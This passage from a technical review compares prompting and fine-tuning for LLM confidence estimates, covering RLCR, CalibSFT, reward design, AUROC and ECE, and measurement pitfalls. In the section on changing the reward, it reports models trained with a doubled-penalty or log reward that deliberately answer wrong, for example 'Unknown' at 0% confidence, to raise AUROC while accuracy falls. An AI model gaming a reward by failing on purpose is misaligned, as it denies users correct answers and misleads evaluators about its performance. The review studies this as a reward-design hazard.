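which is highest at $c = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.27 on average, 0.5 earns 0.35 and 0.6 earns 0.36. The best possible reward, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

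To earn the highest total reward, a model has to give different confidence to answers with different chances of being right. But an overconfident model can earn much of the reward without doing so. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and always states 95%. Switching to 60% for every answer raises its average reward by $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$. After that, any further gain from confidence must come from resolution, which was only 0.007 to 0.040 in the ten-answer example.

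### A training run in which AUROC did not rise

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on about 37,000 mathematics problems. They also trained the model with two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. Across the three runs, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

On separate tests, however, average AUROC rose from 0.719 for the untrained model to 0.824 for the finished RLCR model on eight mathematics benchmarks, and from 0.657 to 0.694 on eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge. So RLCR can improve separation more than the training curves alone suggest.

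The choice of questions may explain the difference. During training, the method kept only questions that the model got right in some of its eight attempts and wrong in others. If the curves come from those questions, they leave out the easiest and hardest ones, which a confidence score can most easily tell apart. The benchmarks include many of these easy and hard questions.

Some of the final results still match the training curves. On MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science problems, RLCR cut ECE from 0.477 to 0.231 but raised AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.616. The model also adjusted its confidence too little between tests. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

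### Why rare confidence values stay rare

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence the model states before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and mostly gave even its wrong answers one of a few high values. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so a model that almost never states 40% gets almost no chance to learn when it should.

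They make this precise for a single question and answer. Suppose the model can state any of the values $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ and states $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average reward for stating $c_i$, and let $J$ be the average over all the values, weighted by how often the model states them. Behind each probability is a raw score $\eta_i$, which training adjusts. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes that score up or down, is

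$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The term in brackets is how much better than average the value is, and $\pi_i$ is how often the model outputs it. A much better value therefore gets only a tiny push if the model almost never outputs it. If one value makes up a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the responses, the sizes of all the pushes add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right and the model can state either 95% or 50%. The average reward is −0.45 for stating 95% and −0.25 for stating 50%, leaving out the reward for correctness, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the model states 50% in 2% of its responses, the push toward 50% is 0.004. If it stated 50% in half of them, the push would be 0.051, about thirteen times as strong.

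Fine-tuning can improve calibration without improving separation because the model shifts more easily between confidence values it already uses. If it already states both 95% and 85% fairly often, it can move from the first to the second, which lowers its average confidence. Separating its likely errors by giving them 30% is harder because the model rarely tries that value. After RLCR, three values still accounted for 68% of the model's responses on the average mathematics benchmark.

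But the bound doesn't prove that the model will get stuck. It limits a single training step on a single answer, and small updates can add up over many steps. A language model also uses the same weights for every question, so learning to state 50% on one question can make it more likely to state 50% on others. The bound is a reason to expect slow progress. Widening the range of confidence before reinforcement learning starts would be a stronger test.

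### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues do this with CalibSFT, a supervised stage that comes before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program grades the answers. If $q$ is the share of right answers to the question and $z$ is the grade of one particular answer, that answer's target confidence is

$$c^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

If the model gets a question right 40 times out of 50, right answers get a target of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4. The average target is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, which matches the model's accuracy on the question. If it gets a question right only 5 times out of 50, the targets are 0.55 and 0.05. So a right answer to a hard question still has a higher target than a wrong answer to an easy one.

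The model always succeeds or always fails on many questions, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore sample 349 responses for each of 100 target values. They train the model on the target confidence for all of these responses, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right. The model can then learn what its errors look like without being trained to repeat them.

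They tested RLCR and four other methods that reward confidence, with and without CalibSFT. In the table, each arrow points from the result without CalibSFT to the result with it. Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
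| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.699 → 0.739 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.668 → 0.712 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.622 → 0.630 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

CalibSFT improved both calibration (ECE) and separation (AUROC) for every method, and accuracy rose slightly. AUROC rose by an average of 6.6 points on mathematics, the subject of the training, but by only 3.2 points on the other benchmarks, even though ECE fell by 14 points there. RLCR and DCPO gave very similar results across random seeds, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

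The second row of the table also shows better calibration with worse separation. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone cut ECE by 21 points but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above the untrained model's level for every method except C3RL.

The gains also made filtering more useful. Wang and colleagues chose confidence thresholds that guarantee, with 95% probability, an error rate of at most 10% among the accepted answers. On mathematics, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the questions under this guarantee without CalibSFT and 63% with it. On the other benchmarks, the plain RLCR model could not answer any questions even when the error limit was 20%, while the model with CalibSFT could answer 20% of them.

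These results fit the explanation that a narrow range of confidence limits reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the effect of that range. CalibSFT widens the range and also teaches the model directly which answers tend to be right, and either change could raise AUROC. When Wang and colleagues didn't balance the target values, the supervised model had a slightly higher AUROC on mathematics (0.817, compared with 0.799 with balancing), even though it mostly stated a confidence of 0 or 1. They compared the two versions only after the supervised stage. Running reinforcement learning from both would show how much the wider range contributes.

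In a smaller supervised experiment, they found that the choice of training targets made a large difference. AUROC on mathematics was 0.681 after training on grades alone, 0.733 on success rates alone and 0.797 on an equal mix of the two. It was 0.719 without any training, so training on grades alone made separation worse. The experiment used ordinary text training, which, with grades as targets, teaches the model to write either "0" or "1" and never a number in between. ConfTuner's loss avoids this problem.

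### Changing the reward

Changing the reward can also help reinforcement learning. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) compares 13 rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence less than RLCR does and others more. The strictest, called the Brier-log hybrid, gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1 - c)$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore earns −1.40, compared with −0.81 under RLCR.

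The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA and BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and reward.

| Reward | Accuracy, BigMath | AUROC, BigMath | ECE, BigMath | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 0.596 | 0.702 | 0.604 | 0.464 |
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.528 | 0.317 | 0.510 | 0.335 |
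| Lenient (Overconfidence-4) | 66.9% | 0.749 | 0.056 | 0.573 | 0.132 |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 0.820 | 0.024 | 0.579 | 0.123 |
| Strict (Brier-log hybrid) | 66.8% | 0.852 | 0.047 | 0.610 | 0.108 |

On BigMath, fine-tuning with a reward for correctness alone cut ECE by more than half, because accuracy rose toward the model's high confidence, but AUROC fell almost to chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR's reward cut ECE from 0.464 to 0.123 but lowered AUROC slightly. Accuracy also rose from 44% to 65%, so the AUROCs before and after training were measured on different sets of errors. Even so, the trained model's confidence poorly separated its remaining errors from its right answers.

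Accuracy on BigMath was nearly the same with all four rewards, which makes them easier to compare. The strict reward gave the highest AUROC, but RLCR had about half the strict reward's ECE, so a developer who chose the reward by ECE would have ended up with an AUROC three points lower. But strict rewards don't always have this advantage. On DeepMath, a set of harder problems, the Brier-log hybrid had a lower AUROC than RLCR, 0.630 against 0.656, and accuracy fell from 41% to 26%.

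On BigMath, the model trained with RLCR's reward had an AUROC of 0.820 over all the problems, but only 0.676 among easy problems, 0.724 among medium and 0.708 among hard. Much of the overall figure therefore comes from telling the difficulty levels apart. But the model also got better at separating its right and wrong answers to problems of similar difficulty, since AUROC had been about 0.57 at each level before reinforcement learning.

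A poorly chosen reward can raise AUROC in a way that nobody wants. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty in RLCR, so that the reward is $z - 2(c - z)^2$. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - 2p(1 - p) = p(2p - 1)$$

on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by failing on purpose. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, this reward raised AUROC to 0.890, compared with 0.747 for RLCR, but accuracy fell from 42% to 29%. A reward based on logarithms reached an AUROC of 0.968 with an accuracy of 9.5%. The models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which counts as an error that confidence separates perfectly.

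Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on this version of HotpotQA. For this newer model, most of the benefit was in the level of confidence. RLCR's reward lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.152, but AUROC, already 0.761 before reinforcement learning, rose only to 0.784. Accuracy rose by ten points.

### Training data without low confidence

Supervised training can fail for a similar reason if its confidence targets cover too narrow a range. Cacioli's first attempt with Gemma 3 4B lowered AUROC, and its training set left out questions for which the model's most frequent answer was wrong. The model had answered 48% of the original 2,000 questions correctly in all ten samples and 36% incorrectly in all ten, so this filter removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the share of answers at the top of the confidence scale rose from 97.7% to 98.4%.

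Gemma had information about its errors before any fine-tuning. A linear probe on its middle layer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.837, and a measure of how spread out its token probabilities were reached 0.701. The failed training therefore can't show that Gemma lacked this information. The later, successful training on all the questions reached only 0.774, though that figure and the probe's describe different answers because fine-tuning changed the model's accuracy.

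Cacioli found no reliable gain from the successful version within groups of questions of similar difficulty. The improvement partly transferred to MMLU, which the training data didn't include, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose, from 54% to 77%, perhaps partly because the fine-tuned model answered in a different format, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Training stages that don't reward confidence

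Most fine-tuning aims at better answers, and any change in confidence is a side effect. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning for one, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, for another, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, for the third. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option on tasks with fixed options, and as P(True) on the others. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

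| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, largely because accuracy rose, but GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and DPO reduced it. On GSM8K, DPO lowered ECE from 0.069 to 0.047, while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Supervised training improved both measures. Its clearest improvement in separation was on TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 even though accuracy fell by less than two points.

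Xie and colleagues explain the difference by what each method optimizes. Supervised training teaches the model to match the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning and DPO keep adding probability to whatever response does better, even if only slightly, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. This explains poor calibration better than poor separation, because probabilities can become too extreme and still keep their order. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was right, so supervised training taught the model to judge answers directly. The result doesn't imply that supervised training on ordinary text would have the same effect.

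They also used the scores to decide when the model should look up information before answering trivia questions. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up from 25% to 31%, because most of its scores were near 0 or 1. With the supervised model, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. But when each model looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with the supervised model and 7.9 with the original, so the main benefit was finer control over how often to look things up.

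Training can also change when a confidence signal is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions from a stronger teacher model, and another used reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

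Measured before the model wrote any reasoning, this score predicted whether the original model would solve a problem, with an average AUROC of 0.594. Supervised training lowered this to 0.526, distillation raised it to 0.644 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. On MATH-500, the largest of the four test sets, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.255. That score still carries information, because reversing its order would give an AUROC of 0.745, but a user would need graded answers to discover that higher confidence made a wrong answer more likely.

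The pattern changed once the models had finished reasoning. For each problem, one majority vote counted all the solutions, and another counted only the 10% with the highest average confidence. Restricting the vote in this way raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Reinforcement learning had thus made confidence useful for choosing among solutions to the same problem, but misleading for predicting which problems the model would solve.

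### Large gains, and a test on which every method failed

Training has also improved separation in the more demanding setting of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In an October 2026 study, confidence training raised agents' AUROC at early steps by 0.05 to 0.10. Early warnings are especially useful because there is still time to change course.

Confidence training on medical images produced larger gains. It reached AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.884, compared with 0.693 and 0.705 for SteerConf, which combines cautious and confident prompts. But on a set where accuracy was only about 20%, every method in the study had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51.

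Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this failure. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got only 21% of PopQA questions right, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.749 before training and 0.769 after RLCR. So a model can get most questions wrong and still tend to give its right answers higher confidence. But if it is guessing, its right answers are right by chance, and nothing it computes distinguishes them from the wrong ones. Any confidence score based on those computations then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whether it comes from a prompt, a probe or fine-tuning.

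Tan and colleagues' results on two versions of HotpotQA suggest how much the available information matters. With RLCR's reward, Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.579 on the ordinary questions. When the researchers randomly removed two source texts from each question, leaving some without the necessary evidence, AUROC was 0.747. The model and the reward were the same, but the model can detect a missing source.

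A less fundamental explanation for the medical result is that the training may not have transferred to that set, just as the gains Steyvers and colleagues found shrank in new domains. Graded answers from the difficult set would help to tell these explanations apart. If a probe or a fine-tuned model trained on some of them separated right answers from wrong ones among the rest, the original training data was the problem. If AUROC stayed near 0.5 even with plenty of such data, the model probably contained no usable information about which answers were right. Improving its confidence would then require a model that reads the images better, or more information about each patient.

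## How measurement choices change the comparison

In the ConfTuner experiments, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 7 to 16 points over a plain prompt. Researchers can shift AUROC by similar amounts without changing the model, by changing how they read the confidence score, combine the test questions or grade the answers. Some of the measured gap between prompting and fine-tuning could therefore come from these choices.

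### Scores with many ties

When stated confidence saturates, many answers tie because they share the same few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label the sentences in SST-2 as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight distinct values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's scores.

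Ties pull AUROC toward 0.5 because each one counts as half. Let $t$ be the share of right–wrong pairs that are tied, and let $A$ be the AUROC among the other pairs. Then

$$\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - t)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the right answer has the higher confidence in 80% of the untied pairs, AUROC is 0.80 with no ties, 0.65 when half the pairs tie, and 0.53 when 90% do. Breaking the ties raises AUROC only if the right answer gets the higher confidence in more than half of them. Breaking them at random would leave AUROC the same on average.

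Merdjanovska and colleagues break ties without any training by using the probabilities behind the written digits. A model that writes "95" also assigned some probability to other digits in each position. Their method replaces the written number with

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d).$$

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence in each of two answers, and the 5 has a probability of 1 both times. The 9 has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, with the rest on 8. Weighting the possible digits by their probabilities gives scores of 94.5 and 91. This method requires access to token probabilities, and it is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent.

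On SST-2, digit weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. But average AUROC over four classification tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and a prompt that asked for two guesses did better, at 0.689. Breaking ties with the digit probabilities therefore recovered little information. Researchers should still measure confidence the same way before and after training. If they compare a fine-tuned model's output probability with an untrained model's written percentage, part of any gain may come from having fewer ties. That part would have been about one point of AUROC here, though it could be larger for a more saturated model.

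### Drawing the accuracy–rejection curve

Ties cause more trouble for another common measure, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. This curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system withholds more of the least confident ones. A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on the curve, so the researcher has to decide how to fill the gaps. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system withholds every answer.

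In the ten-answer example from the first section, the model was right on four of six answers at 95% confidence and two of four at 85%. The curve has points at 60% accuracy with nothing withheld and 67% with the lower group withheld. Joining the points with straight lines, including a final line up to 100% accuracy with everything withheld, gives an area of 0.753. Holding accuracy level until the next usable threshold gives 0.640. A constant confidence of 60%, which can't identify any errors, would have an area of 0.80 with straight lines, which is better than the real scores, and 0.60 with steps, which is worse.

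This choice reordered the methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested on Qwen3-32B:

| Confidence score | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Share of scores at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Plain stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of several stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
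| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. The researchers recommend computing the area with steps, which gives a result much closer to what a user could achieve but slightly favors scores with many distinct values. In the ten-answer example, breaking the ties at random would raise the stepwise area from 0.640 to about 0.65. This bias may explain some of the benefit of digit weighting, which raised the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736 while AUROC rose by less than a point.

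Calculating AUROC requires straight lines across ties in the ROC curve. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on predicting where species live, explains that tied scores produce diagonal segments in this curve. With those diagonals, the area under the curve equals the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half.

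### Hard questions and wrong answers in one pool

Suppose a test has ten easy questions and ten hard ones. The model gets nine of the easy questions right and states 95% confidence on all ten. It gets three of the hard questions right and states 85% on all ten. AUROC is 0.5 within each set, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

Pooling the sets gives 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which form 96 pairs. In 63 pairs, a right answer to an easy question outranks a wrong answer to a hard one. In 3 pairs, a wrong answer to an easy question outranks a right answer to a hard one. The remaining 30 pairs are ties within a set, and each counts as half, so AUROC is $(63 + 15)/96 = 78/96 = 0.81$.

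This confidence is useful to someone who receives both easy and hard questions, since checking the ten answers at 85% finds seven of the eight errors. It doesn't help someone who receives only hard questions, because it separates hard questions from easy ones but doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the hard ones. The pooled AUROC doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of separation.

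A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows how high AUROC can go on difficulty alone. Each question has a chance $p$ of a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the confidence score is $p$ itself, whatever the answer. Right answers then have density $2p$ and wrong ones $2(1-p)$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The score is also almost perfectly calibrated, yet it can never help choose between two answers to the same question.

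The same paper gives a rough way to estimate how much of a trained method's lead comes from question difficulty. It compares stated confidence with two probes, one of which reads the model's activations before it answers. The table gives average AUROCs on science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about often obscure facts (PopQA).

| Score | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 |
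| Probe on the question alone | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the question and answer | 0.75 | 0.88 |

On PopQA, the full probe led stated confidence by 22 points, and 16 of those points could be gained without seeing the answer. On SciQ, it led by 11 points, and 4 could be gained that way. The split is approximate, partly because the researchers also tested GPT-4o, whose activations they couldn't probe. But it suggests that training's advantage depends heavily on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty.

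Token probabilities show a similar pattern. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many responses per question from five reasoning models on competition mathematics and hard science questions. They scored each response by the gap between the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the response. Right responses scored higher than wrong responses to other questions 80.1% of the time, but higher than wrong responses to the same question only 58.3% of the time. The pooled AUROC of 0.799 therefore almost entirely reflected comparisons between questions.

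Much of that difference came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. In a test limited to questions with both right and wrong responses, the score ranked questions by the model's success rate with a concordance of 0.666 and ranked responses to the same question with an AUROC of 0.615. Concordance is the equivalent of AUROC for outcomes with more than two levels. The difference between the two figures was no longer statistically clear.

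Pooling datasets can change which method scores higher. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses four sets of questions about sound, images and video, with accuracy ranging from about 40% to over 80%. For answers from the open model MiniCPM, a prompt asking how likely the answer was to be correct had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, and a small classifier trained on graded answers had 0.650. When AUROC was computed on each set and then averaged, the prompt had 0.656 and the classifier had 0.660. The prompt's lead in the pooled score came from giving higher confidence on the easier sets.

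A pooled result can also hide a different result on a small dataset. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence score reached a pooled AUROC of 0.88, against 0.72 for a prompted judge. But 10,541 of the answers came from SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and only 164 from TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA the judge scored higher, about 0.7 against 0.6, though there were too few answers to tell which method was better.

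### The text around the answer

The text before an answer can change its confidence score even if the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (20 combinations). Each model answered each question and stated its confidence once. Kim and Kang then varied only the text before the answer when computing its token probability, keeping the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed.

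The first comparison was between stated confidence and token probability computed after a bare question. The absolute gap in AUROC averaged 0.145, usually in favor of stated confidence. Computing token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer raised its average AUROC by 0.189, from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 of stated confidence. Token probability's AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, and in 8 of them the higher-scoring measure switched by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Rescaling can't explain the shift.

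The intermediate steps show which part of the text mattered. Positive gaps favor stated confidence.

| Text before the answer | Average AUROC gap |
|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" | +0.134 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | +0.153 |
| An added instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The full prompt, asking for a guess and its probability | −0.055 |

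Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. A likely reason is that a chat model would often answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly measures how the model would have phrased its answer. When the models chose a letter from listed options, the shift averaged only 0.043 and never changed which score was better.

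These results concern two scores from untrained models, so they don't directly measure the benefit of fine-tuning, but they show how much the measured benefit can depend on the baseline. If a study read an untrained model's token probability after a bare question, and a fine-tuned model's after the prompt used in training, it could report a gain of nearly 20 points that better placement would have produced without fine-tuning. Comparisons of two stated percentages, such as ConfTuner's, don't have this problem.

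Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang had the models rate their confidence in answers supplied to them. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, switching from the first listed alternative to the standard form raised confidence by 11 points, although both were right. Across all four datasets, the standard right answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. A test in which the rated answers differ in style could therefore measure style more than correctness.

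Rewording the instructions usually changes stated confidence much less than it changes P(True) or the score from a probe that reads the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* used ten versions of the instruction to answer briefly, and compared scores only where the answers had the same meaning. On SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation across versions averaged 1 to 2 percentage points for stated confidence, 5 to 7 for P(True), and 8 to 11 for the probe. But P(True) and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did on both datasets. Robustness to rewording doesn't make a score good at finding errors, since a model that always states 95% is perfectly robust but gives right and wrong answers the same score.

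### Adjusting for how well the model does the task

AUROC also tends to rise when a model gets better at the task itself. Psychologists met this problem in studies of human confidence, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain the usual correction. It starts from a task with two possible responses, such as labeling a sentence positive or negative. If $H$ is the share of positive sentences that a model labels positive, and $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it also labels positive, its ability at the task is

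$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $H$ at 84% and $F$ at 16%, $d'$ is about 2.

The theory assumes that each sentence produces some internal evidence, which is normally distributed around one average for positive sentences and another for negative ones. The model picks a label according to which side of a cutoff the evidence falls on. An ideal observer then bases its confidence on the evidence's distance from the cutoff, so the strength of the evidence limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. With equally many positive and negative sentences and no preference for either label, ideal observers with a $d'$ of 1, 2 and 3 are right 69%, 84% and 93% of the time. Their AUROCs are about 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90, and differ only because the evidence is stronger at higher $d'$, since each observer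 uses all its evidence.

*Meta-d′* turns this around. It is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence scores actually observed. The *M-ratio* divides it by the real value:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that it uses 70% of it.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. Each task had at least 10,000 trials per model. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence did not fully reflect the available evidence.

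Adjusting for ability mattered most in comparisons between tasks. AUROC closely followed $d'$ (rank correlation 0.9), while the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek didn't differ significantly across tasks. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. AUROC and M-ratio largely agreed in comparisons between models on the same task. If a prompt and a fine-tuned model score the same answers, $d'$ is the same for both, so dividing by it to get the M-ratio can't change which one better separates right answers from wrong ones. The adjustment is useful when fine-tuning also changes accuracy, but fine-tuning barely changed accuracy in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

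The M-ratio isn't completely independent of the level of confidence, however. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that people who tend to give higher confidence also get somewhat higher M-ratios. This makes the M-ratio less reliable for comparing methods that often change the level of confidence.

It also doesn't suit most of the tests used to compare prompting with fine-tuning. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that an open-ended question has no pair of responses from which to compute $d'$. Researchers can substitute "right" and "wrong" for the two responses, but then both parts of the ratio come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which holds it near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli dropped the M-ratio from the paper's final version for this reason and used

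$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})},$$

the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. On TriviaQA, with token probability as the confidence score, this ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Gemma was the most accurate of the four models tested and Llama the least.

The objection also applies to Dai and Wang's results. They report that asking for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 raised the M-ratio of all seven models tested, by 0.03 to 0.08. But they computed $d'$ from the confidence scores too, so their ratio doesn't adjust for ability at the task. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100% confidence, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. On a single dataset, those figures would limit AUROC to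 about 0.57, yet the reported average is 0.79. Averaging over three datasets could explain some of the difference, but probably not all. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence that it improves separation is weak.

Grading errors substantially changed the results in Cacioli's study. The first automatic grader often missed right answers inside longer sentences. Compared with human grading, it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43% to 56%, lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792, and moved it from first to third of four models on the information measure. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers shorter or more uniform, so the same fault could bias a comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models in either direction.

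### Minimum conditions for a fair test

The prompted model and the fine-tuned copy should score the same fixed answers and use the same graded examples, as in the decisive experiment described earlier. People should also check a sample of the grades.

Both methods should report confidence in the same form, either a written number or a probability. If the probabilities of the digits are available, weighting the digits by their probabilities can show how much of the difference between methods comes from tied scores. The comparison should include the full text of each prompt, the number of distinct scores and the share of tied pairs. Any token probability used as a baseline should come from the prompt that produced the answer.

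Studies should report AUROC separately for each dataset and also among answers to the same question. They should include a baseline score trained on the questions alone, because if a fine-tuned model can't beat it, the results show only that the model can identify hard questions. They should also give a confidence interval for the difference between methods, calculated from the same questions for each method and accounting for correlation among answers to the same question.

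Developers who plan to replace the original model with the fine-tuned one need a second test, in which each model produces its own answers. Because the two models make different errors, this test should compare AUROC and also how many right and wrong answers each model would release if both withheld the same share.
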